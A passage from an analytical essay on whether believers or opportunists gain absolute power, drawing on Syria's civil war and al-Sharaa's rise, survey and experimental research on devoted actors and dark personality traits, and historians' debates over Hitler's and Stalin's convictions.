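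Islamic State also besieged the Kurdish town of Kobani, on the Turkish border. American aircraft helped the defenders, whose militia became the core of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an alliance of Kurdish and Arab fighters. The SDF took Raqqa in October 2017 and, in March 2019, the last village Islamic State held in Syria. By then Islamic State had also fought Iraq, Iran, Turkey, Russia, Assad and most other rebels, many of whom were enemies of one another.

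Islamic State provoked its enemies into fighting harder, as Balcells and Kalyvas think revolutionary socialists did, but on a much larger scale. Krcmaric attributes the American strikes to doctrine. But the United States bombed Nusra without sending a ground army against it, so doctrine alone probably doesn't explain the scale of the campaign against Islamic State. Islamic State also made enemies through its conquests, its attacks abroad and its refusal to deal with anyone.

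### From al-Qaeda's branch to the government of Idlib

Al-Sharaa announced his break with al-Qaeda in July 2016 and renamed his group. The analyst Adrian Shtuni writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, that the group kept the same leaders, core fighters and funding networks. In January 2017 it merged with four smaller Islamist groups to form Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS). Al-Qaeda loyalists left and founded Hurras al-Din in 2018.

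HTS defeated Ahrar al-Sham in 2017 and became the strongest force in the north-western province of Idlib, which it ruled through a civilian administration called the Syrian Salvation Government. It could not hold the province alone, and Drevon and Haenni (2021), in *How global jihad relocalises and where it leads*, argue that it needed the rivalries between foreign powers to protect it. A government offensive with Russian air support took much of the rebels' territory in 2019 and early 2020, until Turkey sent more troops and agreed a ceasefire with Russia. If HTS had refused on principle to cooperate with Turkey, a secular state and NATO member, it would probably have lost Idlib.

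HTS dealt with other rebels through bargaining and force. Schwab finds that HTS built joint military and governing bodies with them and had established ways to settle disputes, which often prevented lasting enmity. A joint Military Council in Idlib gradually took over, and its member groups lost their independence. The Counter Extremism Project's *A short history of HTS and important affiliated groups in Syria* is more critical, stressing that HTS turned on former allies while promoting an image of moderation. The two accounts are compatible, because Schwab also says that groups did not always join willingly.

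HTS also changed how it governed. *Transformed by the People*, a 2025 book by Haenni and Drevon based partly on interviews with al-Sharaa, describes how HTS revised its interpretation of Islamic law and its approach to religious minorities. Most people in Idlib were conservative Muslims but not jihadists, and Haenni and Drevon argue that their established beliefs pushed HTS to adapt. HTS had also avoided writing down its doctrine, so it had fewer commitments to retract.

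In Walter's theory, believers in the ranks help hold leaders to their promises. Al-Sharaa gradually removed this constraint. Many who objected to his break with al-Qaeda left, and HTS then hunted down loyalists of al-Qaeda and Islamic State from 2020 to 2024. Drevon gives this as one reason the remaining foreign fighters accepted al-Sharaa's authority, according to *Where Did All the Jihadis Go?*, Angle Anchor Voice's commentary on Drevon's September 2026 working paper. The other reason is that their home countries would not take them back, so their safety depended on obeying him.

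### Why the rebels won in 2024

On 27 November 2024 HTS and its allies attacked from Idlib, and they took Aleppo within days. The SNA opened its own front in the north, and rebels from southern Syria also advanced on Damascus. Daily Sabah's *Syria marks 2 years since offensive that reshaped nation's future* (2026) dates the capture of Damascus to 8 December. Assad then fled to Russia.

The government's weakness best explains how quickly HTS won. HTS had expected to need six to twelve months to take Aleppo, but it took both Aleppo and Damascus in under two weeks. Assad's ally Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just killed the leader and many commanders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Assad's soldiers were badly paid, and many did not fight.

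Organisation helps to explain why HTS led the offensive. The SNA had some 40,000 fighters and Turkish money, and it faced the same weakened government, but its factions had spent years fighting one another. HTS had a unified command and a military academy. Since its defeats of 2019–20, HTS had improved and Assad's allies had grown weaker, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed by comparing that campaign with the later offensive.

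Turkey's protection kept HTS alive after 2020, and allied rebel groups added men and opened further fronts. The effect of doctrine is harder to isolate. It attracted committed fighters early in the war, and Shtuni thinks thousands of foreign jihadists played a decisive role in the final victory. But HTS won only after abandoning its ties to al-Qaeda, while Islamic State kept to its doctrine and lost its territory. Radical doctrine probably helped most between 2012 and 2014, when groups were competing for recruits, and later became a liability.

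### Al-Sharaa in power

Al-Sharaa became president on 29 January 2025. The new authorities dissolved Assad's army and ordered the rebel factions, including HTS, to join a new one. In March he approved a five-year transition that was to end with a permanent constitution and an election by 2030.

He has been conciliatory abroad. Shtuni points out that his victory speech did not mention holy war or the enforcement of Islamic law. In November 2025 he became the first Syrian president to visit the White House, and Syria joined the coalition against Islamic State. American troops left Syria in April 2026, and Washington removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in August. On 2 December 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported, in *On the way to American weapons in Syria?*, that President Donald Trump had made Syria eligible for American military aid.

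His record at home is more violent. In March 2025 Assad loyalists ambushed government forces on the coast, and pro-government militias responded by killing Alawites, members of Assad's religious minority. Monitors counted more than 1,000 dead, most of them Alawite civilians. In July, fighting between government-aligned forces and Druze militias in the southern province of Suwayda killed over 1,000 people, again mostly civilians.

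In January 2026 government troops took Raqqa and most of the north-east from the SDF. Syria in Transition's *Live by the sword* (2026) describes this as a choice of force over dialogue, made with the cooperation of Turkey, Russia and the United States. The SDF was disciplined, its leaders had their own doctrine of leftist Kurdish self-rule, and it had defeated Islamic State with American help. Washington had cut the group's funding a month before the attack. The SDF's defeat suggests that conviction and discipline could not replace a foreign protector in this war.

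The SDF announced its dissolution in August 2026. Al-Sharaa had decreed new rights for Kurds, and on 26 November he appointed the Kurdish politician Ilham Ahmad to parliament, according to Arab News' *Syria president appoints Syrian Kurdish leader Elham Ahmad as MP*. He names a third of the members and electoral bodies choose the rest, with no direct popular vote.

The institutions that could restrain al-Sharaa are weak. *Two years on*, a December 2026 assessment for the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the transition timetable seems to have dropped off the agenda, that the cabinet has met only a handful of times, and that parliament has little influence. According to Drevon, a National Security Council chaired by al-Sharaa makes the important decisions. The council's ministers and intelligence chief all come from HTS, as does every corps commander in the army. Since June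 2025 the defence ministry has paid soldiers directly, which makes it harder for commanders to build private followings.

Al-Sharaa has also put a Jordanian in command of the Republican Guard, which protects him. Shtuni suggests that foreigners are less likely to plot a coup because they have no political base in Syria. Egorov and Sonin similarly expect rulers who fear plots to prefer safe subordinates to able ones.

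Al-Sharaa may be close to absolute power, but he does not clearly have it. Suwayda largely runs itself. When protests over fuel prices spread across the country in September 2026 and reached Idlib, the government partly reversed the increase. Khaddour (2026), in *An Army of "Sons of the Regions"*, warns that the army's diffuse structure could reinforce the country's divisions, though Drevon finds that HTS has been breaking up the old factions. Nobody knows whether senior HTS men could remove al-Sharaa.

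### Three readings of al-Sharaa

Some observers see Ahmed al-Sharaa as an opportunist who used an extreme doctrine for as long as it helped him. He left the Islamic State of Iraq for al-Qaeda and later left al-Qaeda too, and each break freed him from a superior or a liability. Daher and Batou (2026), in *Where is Ahmed al-Sharaa's Syria heading?*, describe a former jihadist who has tried to rebrand himself while consolidating authoritarian rule. But he joined the insurgency in Iraq when it offered little prospect of ruling anything, and he spent years in prison. An ambitious cynic had safer options, so al-Sharaa probably believed in the cause at the time.

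Others see al-Sharaa as a believer who has changed only his tactics. In the Washington Institute's *The Age of Political Jihadism*, Aaron Zelin wrote that HTS had lost interest in global jihad, but he also called its rule in Idlib a new stage in the jihadist movement's progress towards lasting government. HTS praised the Hamas attack on Israel of October 2023. Paul (2026), in *Damascus Between Redemption and Relapse*, objects that Syrian textbooks still refer to martyrdom. In January 2025 al-Sharaa said Syria was moving towards democracy if that meant people choosing their rulers and representatives, a careful answer that left open which laws those representatives could pass. However, he has also joined an American-led war on other jihadists and arrested foreign fighters who had helped him win. A believer might make these compromises to survive, but each one makes the doctrine he is supposed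 to be protecting harder to recognise.

Haenni and Drevon make the strongest case that responsibility changed al-Sharaa. They compare HTS to the French revolutionaries of Thermidor, who moderated when they had to govern. In Thurston's *Seven Questions for Jérôme Drevon on Jihadi Politics in Syria and Beyond*, Drevon argues that the practical demands of governing tend to prevail over ideological debate. The timing supports them, because HTS changed much of its conduct in Idlib years before it took national power. But an opportunist would have made the same concessions to the people he ruled, and interviews with leaders who want foreign recognition cannot show whether their final goals changed. Jensehaugen (2025), in a review of *Transformed by the People*, thinks the movement's moderation should be taken seriously but that it may be too early to judge.

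Al-Sharaa's early sacrifices make a lifelong opportunist unlikely, and his break with global jihad has lasted too long and brought him too many enemies to be a simple disguise. He may have become more opportunist over time, or kept a milder Islamist programme that he still believes in. His future choices would be most informative if they forced him to give up something:

| Situation | Opportunist | Believer who adapted | Believer whom responsibility changed |
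|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign support no longer depends on moderation | Keeps whatever policy best protects his rule | Introduces stricter religious law | Leaves the law much as it is |
| HTS veterans demand stricter law and the public resists | Sides with whoever could remove him | Sides with the veterans when he safely can | Seeks a settlement the public accepts, even at some risk |
| He expects to lose a fair election | Cancels or rigs it | Might give way to a like-minded successor, but not to a secular rival | Might accept defeat, if he now values public consent |

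None of these tests has taken place. The end of sanctions gives him more freedom, but Syria still needs foreign money, and American law requires regular reviews of his conduct. Delaying the election would not show whether he is an opportunist or a believer, since either could want to stay in office.

### How far Syria's war generalises

Syria's war alone is enough to disprove a claim that allows no exceptions, because the most extreme rebels did not win, and a leader who had built an army of believers gave up much of their programme and stayed in charge. The war also shows that the same doctrine can attract recruits at one stage and make enemies at another. A count that records only each group's aims and the final result would miss this change.

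Syria's civil war is very weak evidence of how often ideologues win. Radicals won if groups are classified by the aims they first professed, whatever al-Sharaa wants today, but his final goals are not yet clear enough to classify him by those instead.

Chance also played a large part. American strikes killed several senior jihadists in Syria. If one had killed al-Sharaa in 2015, Nusra might have stayed with al-Qaeda or broken apart, and the same war might now look like proof that jihadists cannot adapt. Al-Sharaa was also able to learn from Islamic State's defeat before he took power, and other groups can now learn from him. In Qantara's *Al-Sharaa and the global jihad*, the analyst Wassim Nasr says al-Qaeda's allies are realising that a political route leads from global jihad to recognition and aid. If they imitate HTS and succeed, their victories will not be independent evidence that its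 strategy generally works.

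## Experiments and surveys on followers and on people who seek power

Psychologists and anthropologists cannot rerun Syria's war with less devout recruits or a more ruthless leader, so they question fighters, run experiments and follow people's careers. Some study whether conviction makes people fight and cooperate, while others study whether manipulative or selfish people rise further than everyone else.

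### Sacred values and identity fusion

The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Ángel Gómez and their colleagues study "devoted actors", whom Atran (2017) describes as people who defend what they cherish out of duty, whatever the likely risks and rewards. In his account, devotion combines a sacred value with identity fusion.

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money, status or any other material benefit. It can be religious, such as Islamic law, or secular, such as democracy or an independent Kurdistan. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* points out that some researchers measure sacredness with a single question about whether a person would compromise the value for a reward. Refusing a hypothetical bribe is easy, so some studies offered participants real money to write privately that they did not believe in God and then burn the paper, according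 to *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025).

Identity fusion is a feeling of being inseparable from a group or, in more recent work, from a value. In one test, people drag a small circle labelled "me" towards a large circle that stands for the group. They count as fused only if they place the small circle at the very centre of the large one.

Atran and his colleagues expect people to be most willing to make sacrifices when they hold a value sacred, are fused with a group that shares it, and feel threatened. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez et al., 2017) reports an online test of this with 816 people in Spain. Among participants reminded of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, those who were fused with Spain and held democracy sacred were the most willing to lose a job, go to jail or die for democracy. The combined effect was small, explaining roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers.

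### Fighters at Kudilah

In early 2016 the same researchers interviewed 56 men who had fought Islamic State at Kudilah, a village in northern Iraq. About 90 jihadists faced several hundred opponents there, and more than half of the jihadists died. The 56 were Peshmerga (Kurdish regional troops), Kurds in the Iraqi army, and Sunni Arab militiamen. The team also interviewed captured Islamic State fighters and members of the PKK, a Marxist Kurdish militant group, but too few of either for statistical analysis, so the statistics describe only Islamic State's opponents.

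The researchers asked each man which of five things he would do for his sacred values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. On average, the Peshmerga said they would do 2.56 of the five, the Iraqi army Kurds 1.82 and the Arab militiamen 1.70.

They also asked the men to choose between their most important groups and values. Fifty-nine percent of the men put at least one value before family, and these men were willing to do more of the five things. In Spain, more than 77% of 545 participants chose the group, usually their family, over the value. The few who put a value before family were more willing to make sacrifices for it, but this choice explained only about 4% of the variation in willingness.

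The captured Islamic State fighters and the PKK members told the researchers that material strength mattered less than what they called spiritual strength, meaning courage and belief in the cause. At Kudilah, men who rated their own side's spiritual strength higher relative to Islamic State's were more willing to make sacrifices. The standardised effect was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would be a very close one, and it was between 0.18 and 0.25 in two of the Spanish studies.

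Gómez et al. found no reliable effect of perceived physical strength, but their sample of 56 men was too small to rule one out. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of about 0.26 half the time.

### Stated willingness and conduct

People who say they would die for a cause may not do so, so Gómez et al. checked the men's answers against their wounds. Of the 56 men, 29 had been wounded, and they expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others. But a wound shows that a man was in danger, which may have been his commander's decision, and being wounded could also have strengthened his commitment. The researchers could not interview men who had died and were unlikely to meet deserters.

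The five-item scale is also a doubtful measure of how well someone fights. A soldier who would give his life but refuses to harm civilians could score one out of five, while a man who would kill and torture civilians but not risk his own life could score two. High scores reflect a fanatic's acceptance of any means more than courage.

Surveys in very different places have found sizeable minorities of devoted actors. According to Atran, they made up about a third of the people sampled in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, and about a fifth of Gazans in early 2025. In Taiwan, 49% of 613 reservists, first responders and others likely to help resist an invasion met the definition, with democracy as their sacred value. These Taiwanese have not had to fight, so nobody knows how many would.

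He also reports a model in which people who are fused with a group see it as spiritually stronger, trust it more, and are therefore more willing to make sacrifices for it. His network replicated the model in 17 studies, but the replications would be more convincing if independent researchers had done them. The order of cause and effect is also uncertain if participants answered all the questions in one sitting, as is usual in surveys, because making sacrifices for a group may lead people to trust it more.

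It is unclear how long fusion lasts. In 35 Spanish prisons, convicted jihadists reported being as attached to their group and religion as when they were sentenced, nearly five years earlier on average, while members of violent gangs reported becoming less attached. But *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (December 2025) concludes that the fusion people feel after suffering together does not last indefinitely. A movement that relies on the memory of a shared ordeal may therefore have to keep renewing its members' commitment.

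### Does devotion win wars?

Atran, Sheikh and Gómez (2014), in *For Cause and Comrade*, suggest that devotion may explain why weak groups survive and often defeat stronger ones. The 2017 study goes further, stating that insurgents since the Second World War have generally prevailed with as little as a tenth of the state's firepower and manpower. This conflicts with Balcells and Kalyvas's figures, in which rebels won only about a quarter of civil wars.

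Devotion explains persistence better than victory. Islamic State's men at Kudilah fought on despite terrible losses, yet their group lost Mosul the following year.

A reputation for devotion may also affect an enemy's morale. Spaniards who saw Islamic State as spiritually strong were the least willing to make sacrifices for democracy or support armed intervention. By contrast, Balcells and Kalyvas think committed revolutionaries provoked governments and wealthy citizens into fighting harder. Both could be true, because a frightened citizen may not want to fight but may still pay taxes for an army. A frightening reputation should then help rebels most against a state that depends on volunteers and cannot easily raise money.

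### Costly rules and the survival of communes

Unlike surveys of what people say they would do, historical records can show how long a group actually lasted. The anthropologist Richard Sosis used nineteenth-century American communes to test whether demanding rules help groups survive. Communes shared work and property, so members could live off others' labour. In a study of 200 communes, he found that secular ones were up to four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in any given year.

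In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Eric Bressler looked at what 83 of these communes had demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or personal belongings. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many costly requirements as the secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but extra requirements made no difference among secular communes.

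If strict rules worked only by screening out uncommitted people, they should have helped secular communes too. Sosis suggests that members follow rules more willingly when they regard them as sacred, because it is hard to show that a divine command serves no purpose. A leader who copied a successful sect's rules without its beliefs might therefore gain little.

There are other explanations. Some religious communes consisted of families who had emigrated together and already trusted one another. Communes that survived for decades had more time to add rules and left more records of them.

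An experiment in Israel avoids some of these problems. Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle paired anonymous members of the same kibbutz, a collective settlement, and let each take money from a shared fund of 100 shekels. If together they took more than 100, they got nothing. If they left some, the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it between them. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones. Religious men, who are expected to pray together three times a day, took less than religious women, and men who went to synagogue more often took less. This suggests that collective ritual helps people cooperate, though more cooperative men may also be more likely to attend.

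Secular armed groups seem able to inspire as much commitment as religious ones. Atran reports that the secular PKK was the only group whose fighters matched Islamic State's in their willingness to make sacrifices. Nineteenth-century secular communes may have had weaker causes than an independent Kurdish homeland.

Surviving is also different from conquering. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had some of the longest-lived communes but never tried to rule anyone else. Groups competing for a state have to recruit quickly and work with outsiders, and rules that cut members off from the world make both harder.

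### What devoted followers allow a leader to do

These studies are mostly about followers and reveal little about leaders' motives. Atran says that a leader can also be a devoted actor, but that his framework is not meant to model elites' decisions directly.

Surveys of followers help show what a leader can get away with. Jihadists in the Spanish prisons were willing to sacrifice more for their value than for their group, and the most devoted participants in these studies kept the value when they had to choose between the two. A captured Islamic State fighter said he would no longer trust the holy warriors if they compromised on Islamic law. The survey of former combatants in Colombia is consistent with these findings. A cynical leader should therefore find it easier to change direction if his men are devoted mainly to him or to one another rather than to a value.

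Sacred values also make it harder for a leader to bargain. Atran and his colleagues found that adding money to a peace deal that required people to give up a sacred value tended to increase their support for violence. A cynical leader might accept such an offer, but he would have to hide it from his followers or persuade them that it left the value intact.

A leader may also be able to appeal to a different value. When Germany invaded in 1941, Stalin called on Soviet citizens to defend their motherland rather than communism, and he stopped the campaign to eliminate the Russian Orthodox Church. As the war turned in his favour, he again stressed communist ideals. Either a cynic or a believing communist could have appealed to patriotism to save the Soviet state.

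Followers can also stay loyal to a cause after losing faith in its leaders. Most Sunni Arabs in camps for displaced people in Iraq had at first welcomed Islamic State but had come to see its rule as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. Most still wanted a caliphate under Islamic law. A new leader who had not built the movement could appeal to people like them, and he would not necessarily have to be sincere.

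### Disagreeable people at work

Studies of people who seek power usually measure personality. Psychologists call people disagreeable if they tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such people gain more power by comparing the personalities of American students with the power they held at work about 14 years later. Measuring personality first matters because power can itself make people more disagreeable.

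The researchers followed 457 people in one study and 214 in another. Participants reported their rank, their influence over decisions and their ability to reward or punish subordinates. In the second study, 540 coworkers also rated the participants.

Disagreeable people had no reliable advantage in gaining power. The standardised effect of disagreeableness on power was 0.045 in the first study and 0.020 in the second. The margins of error included zero and extended to about 0.15, so a small advantage is possible. Extraversion, which covers sociability, energy and assertiveness, had an effect of about 0.25 in both studies.

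The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more often, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and caring, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People who built alliances with influential colleagues tended to have the most power, and disagreeable people were no more likely than others to do this.

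Anderson and colleagues also asked whether disagreeable people did better in organisations with a harsh, selfish and suspicious culture, the closest thing in the data to a violent political movement. The evidence that they did was too weak to be reliable in the first study and weaker still in the second.

The result is evidence against the idea that nastiness helps people rise, but it is much weaker evidence about whether cynicism does, because disagreeableness is not the same as opportunism. A charming person who cares only about power may come across as agreeable, and a sincere revolutionary may be quarrelsome and cold.

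### Psychopathy, narcissism and adaptability

Psychologists often group three traits as the "dark triad". Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Narcissism involves grandiosity and a craving for admiration, and Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate people strategically. In these studies, the terms describe differences among ordinary people rather than psychiatric diagnoses.

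*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 92 samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Credé said there is no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites (Iowa State University, 2018). The small advantage in becoming a leader applied to men, while organisations tended to penalise women for similar behaviour. In their own summary, Landay and Harms conclude that selection procedures fail to screen out psychopathic men.

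*Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no more effective as leaders. Their extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders, which is consistent with the results from Anderson's students. Someone equally outgoing but less self-absorbed should be just as likely to become one.

Manipulative people do not seem to gain by being better at their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covered 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did their jobs somewhat worse.

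Self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit an audience, is closer to what an opportunist does. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, Wang and Pinto, 2023) combined 55 samples totalling 9,029 people and found that high self-monitors were more likely to become leaders and were more effective in the role. This is some of the best evidence from psychology that adaptability helps people rise. But believers can also adapt how they present themselves, as Khomeini seems to have done in exile, so self-monitoring measures flexibility about means but not a person's ultimate aims.

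### Expert ratings of autocrats

Autocrats rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses more than 1,800 scholars' ratings of 157 politicians who competed in elections between 2016 and 2019. Fourteen of them are right-wing leaders whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump, and the paper compares these 14 with the other candidates. Scores for each trait run from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

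| Trait | 14 "autocrats" | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The study reports a gap in psychopathy of 0.67 standard deviations between the autocrats and all other candidates. That figure seems to come from a formula for groups of equal size. With the actual group sizes of 14 autocrats and 143 others, the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for personality research. The gap between the autocrats and other right-wing candidates is smaller, and for Machiavellianism it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

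The ratings may partly reflect the behaviour that led observers to call these leaders autocratic. An expert who knows that a president threatens journalists will probably rate him as callous. An average of about six experts rated each candidate, using two questions per trait. The experts leaned slightly left, which might have made them harsher towards right-wing leaders, though comparing these leaders with other right-wing candidates reduces this problem.

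The study also cannot show that dark traits help people win power. Nai and Toros included only autocrats who had already won it, and left out far-right leaders such as Marine Le Pen who had not gained national office. Some of the 14 had governed for years before the experts rated them, so holding power might have changed them. The study excludes China and North Korea because they have no competitive elections, so it provides little evidence about rulers with absolute power.

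Nai (2019) compared candidates' personality ratings with their election results. Candidates rated as more psychopathic or more conscientious tended to win more votes, while extraversion may have been a disadvantage. In a 2025 report on later work from the same research programme, VU Amsterdam said that dark personality traits were especially common among authoritarian and populist leaders, and that researchers thought these leaders' confrontational style made the public less willing to cooperate.

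### From offices to contests for a state

The election results differ from those in offices, where extraversion helped and psychopathy had little effect. Angela Merkel, who led Germany for 16 years, had the lowest extraversion score of all 157 politicians. Anderson warned that his findings did not apply directly to electoral politics, though he told Medical Xpress (2020) that disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep the alliances they need.

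An office bully can't imprison the colleagues he offends, and they can complain to his boss or find another job. In a civil war or a one-party state, a bully may be able to kill the people he offends, so intimidation should bring him more power and unpopularity should hurt him less. But his allies may also be armed, and if they expect him to turn on them, they have a strong reason to attack first. Ruthlessness is therefore probably most useful to someone who can hide it until he controls the police or army.

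The studies also measure what happens to most people, whereas absolute rulers are extremely rare. A trait that does not raise people's average level of power can still be common at the very top if it makes careers more variable. Suppose that callous and kind people reach the same average level of power, but the spread is 20% wider among callous people because some rise quickly and others get fired. About 1 in 740 kind people would then be more than three of their group's standard deviations above the average, and about 1 in 160 callous people would pass the same level. Anderson's finding of no average advantage is therefore compatible with callous people being several times as likely to get that far.

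Even if callous people were overrepresented among absolute rulers, most of those rulers might not be opportunists. A fanatic may feel little remorse because he thinks his victims are evil, and he may be convinced of his own historic importance, so experts could rate him as highly on psychopathy and narcissism as a man who wants only luxury. To tell the two apart, psychologists would have to measure belief in a doctrine separately from callousness, before the contest for power was decided.

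## What private records show about rulers' beliefs

Historians infer what rulers believed from letters, minutes, diaries and, for Saddam Hussein, tape recordings, because no psychologist measured Hitler's or Stalin's belief in a doctrine before he took power. They compare what a ruler said in private with what he said in public, look for times when he gave up power or safety for his doctrine, and examine what he did once nobody could threaten him.

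### Three tests of belief

| Test | What points to belief | How a cynic could pass | How a believer could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private speech | He uses the same ideas in private as in public | He keeps up the act because his subordinates believe | He hides his real aims from the public |
| Price in power | He loses power or safety by following the doctrine | He expected the policy to pay, and miscalculated | He gives way for now, to keep the power he needs later |
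| Conduct once secure | He carries out the programme when he no longer has to | The programme also weakens possible rivals | He never feels secure, or learns that the programme does harm |

Private speech is good evidence of a ruler's beliefs only if a cynic would have spoken differently to the same listeners. Suppose a ruler seems equally likely to be a believer or a cynic. A believer would defend the doctrine at nine private meetings in ten, and a cynic surrounded by believing colleagues would defend it at six in ten. A record of him defending it raises the chance that he believes it only from 50% to 60%. If he was talking to an old friend, to whom a cynic would defend the doctrine only one time in ten, the same words raise the chance to 90%.

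Records can also be unreliable. On 22 August 1939, shortly before Germany invaded Poland, Hitler addressed his senior commanders. According to one account, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, responded with a war dance. H. W. Koch, in a collection edited by Robertson (1971), *The Origins of the Second World War*, traces this account to an unnamed officer, from whom it reached an American journalist through two other people. General Erich von Manstein, who attended, denied that Göring had danced. Other records are forgeries. In 1983 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, a leading expert on Hitler, "hastily endorsed" a set of Hitler diaries that turned out to be fake (*Introducing Mr. Trevor-Roper*, The National Interest).

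When historians look for what a ruler sacrificed for his beliefs, they have to separate the harm a policy did to the country from the harm it did to him. A famine may kill millions without endangering the ruler who caused it. Historians also need to know what he expected at the time, because a ruler ruined by a policy may have thought it was safe.

### Hitler: Bullock, Trevor-Roper and Taylor

The British historian Alan Bullock published *Hitler: A Study in Tyranny* in 1952, using documents the Allies had collected for the Nuremberg trials. Dickson and Harris (2008), in *Alan Louis Charles Bullock*, find the book ambiguous about what drove Hitler. Bullock described Hitler's passionate belief in race and struggle, but concluded that his dictatorship had no idea behind it except extending his own power and the nation's.

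Trevor-Roper took Bullock to be describing a man who wanted only power. He objected in his 1953 introduction to Hitler's *Table Talk*, a record of private wartime conversations. In a passage that The Spectator (1962) quoted, he asked whether "a mere adventurer" could have done what Hitler did. He thought Hitler had a definite theory of history, in which Germany had to expand eastwards and defeat Russian communism. In the conversations, Hitler was talking mostly to aides and guests who had no hold over him, so he had little reason to pretend. But the text comes from aides' notes rather than recordings, and Hitler's private secretary, Martin Bormann, oversaw it.

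In 1961 another British historian, A. J. P. Taylor, went further than Bullock and portrayed Hitler as an ordinary German statesman who wanted to restore his country's position in Europe and waited for other governments to give him opportunities. Taylor treated the talk of an eastern empire as a fantasy Hitler used to justify conquests he had already made. He also argued that Germany had rearmed too little by 1939 to have been planning a general war.

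Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler had set out his eastern programme in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, repeated it for years, and then carried it out. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler privately told his military leaders that he meant to conquer land in the east. His public professions of peace at the time concealed a doctrine he held.

Much of the dispute concerned a meeting on 5 November 1937, which Colonel Friedrich Hossbach recorded. Hitler told his foreign minister, war minister and service chiefs that Germany needed more land, could get it only by force, and must act by 1943–45 at the latest. He said it should overthrow Austria and Czechoslovakia first. Taylor thought Hitler was manoeuvring to win support for more arms spending. Trevor-Roper replied that historians can read a document's contents but often have to guess its purpose. The three men who had expressed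 doubts at the meeting lost their posts within three months, and Germany took over both countries within eighteen months.

Bullock also came to disagree with Taylor. In a 1967 lecture, reprinted in Robertson's collection, he pointed out that Germany was devoting hardly more of its economy to war when it attacked France in 1940 and Russia in 1941 than it had in 1939. Nobody doubts that Hitler planned those attacks, so limited rearmament in 1939 cannot show that he wanted peace. Economic historians have since estimated German military spending to be higher than Bullock did, which weakens Taylor's case further.

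Bullock (1965), in *The War That Had To Be*, wrote that Hitler's career was remarkable for both "his opportunism and his consistency". In a lecture, he argued that historians had to combine the fanatic and the opportunist. His best example was the takeover of Austria in March 1938. Hitler had called for union with Austria on the first page of *Mein Kampf*, but he improvised the invasion in a few days. In 1994 Bullock said of Hitler, "I originally thought he was driven simply by the lust for power."

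Most historians now side with Trevor-Roper on Hitler's aims. Evans, in *Hitler and the origins of the war, 1919-1939*, points to evidence, found since Taylor's book, of far-reaching plans for an eastern empire. Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, calls Taylor's comparison of Hitler with earlier German policymakers a profound error. Taylor (1981), in *1939 Revisited*, accepted that his book was in many ways out of date. But *Enigma of Evil*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times review of a book of interviews with scholars, found virtually no consensus on whether Hitler fully believed his own racist doctrines.

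The murder of the Jews is the best evidence that Hitler believed his own doctrine. In 1942 army officials in occupied Poland complained that they were losing skilled Jewish workers needed for war production, and the SS overrode them. In the early summer of 1944, as the Allies landed in France and the Red Army advanced, Germany deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths. Historians disagree about how much the genocide damaged the war effort. Hitler may have thought it did no damage because he regarded Jews as a wartime enemy, but only someone who believed the doctrine would have seen them that way. On 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself, when he had no power left to gain by pretending, he dictated a testament telling his successors to uphold the racial laws.

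### Stalin: Kotkin's Marxist and the case for a power-seeker

The historian Stephen Kotkin, who is writing a multi-volume biography of Joseph Stalin, concludes that Stalin held his convictions deeply. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, he says that formerly secret documents show Stalin and other Communists speaking the same way behind closed doors as they did in public. Kotkin rejects the view, often expressed by Stalin's opponents, that Stalin was a mediocre official who cared only about power.

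Kotkin also relies on Stalin's treatment of the peasants. From late 1929 the state forced millions of households to give up their land and animals to collective farms. Peasants rioted and slaughtered their livestock, and the famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. When asked in Open's *Stalin was a man of surpassing intelligence and willpower* whether Stalin could have consolidated power without this campaign, Kotkin answered that people had too long seen Stalin as interested only in power for its own sake.

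Stalin seems to have accepted serious unrest for the sake of doctrine when he collectivised farming. He was already the strongest man in the party and could have let peasants go on farming privately, as Lenin had in 1921. Instead he provoked so much unrest that he had to call a temporary halt in March 1930. A sceptic can reply that collective farms gave the state control over grain, and that Stalin used the policy to defeat Nikolai Bukharin, who opposed it. But their rivalry cannot explain why Stalin resumed the campaign after the halt, because Bukharin had lost his seat in the party's ruling committee by November 1929, before the worst of the campaign.

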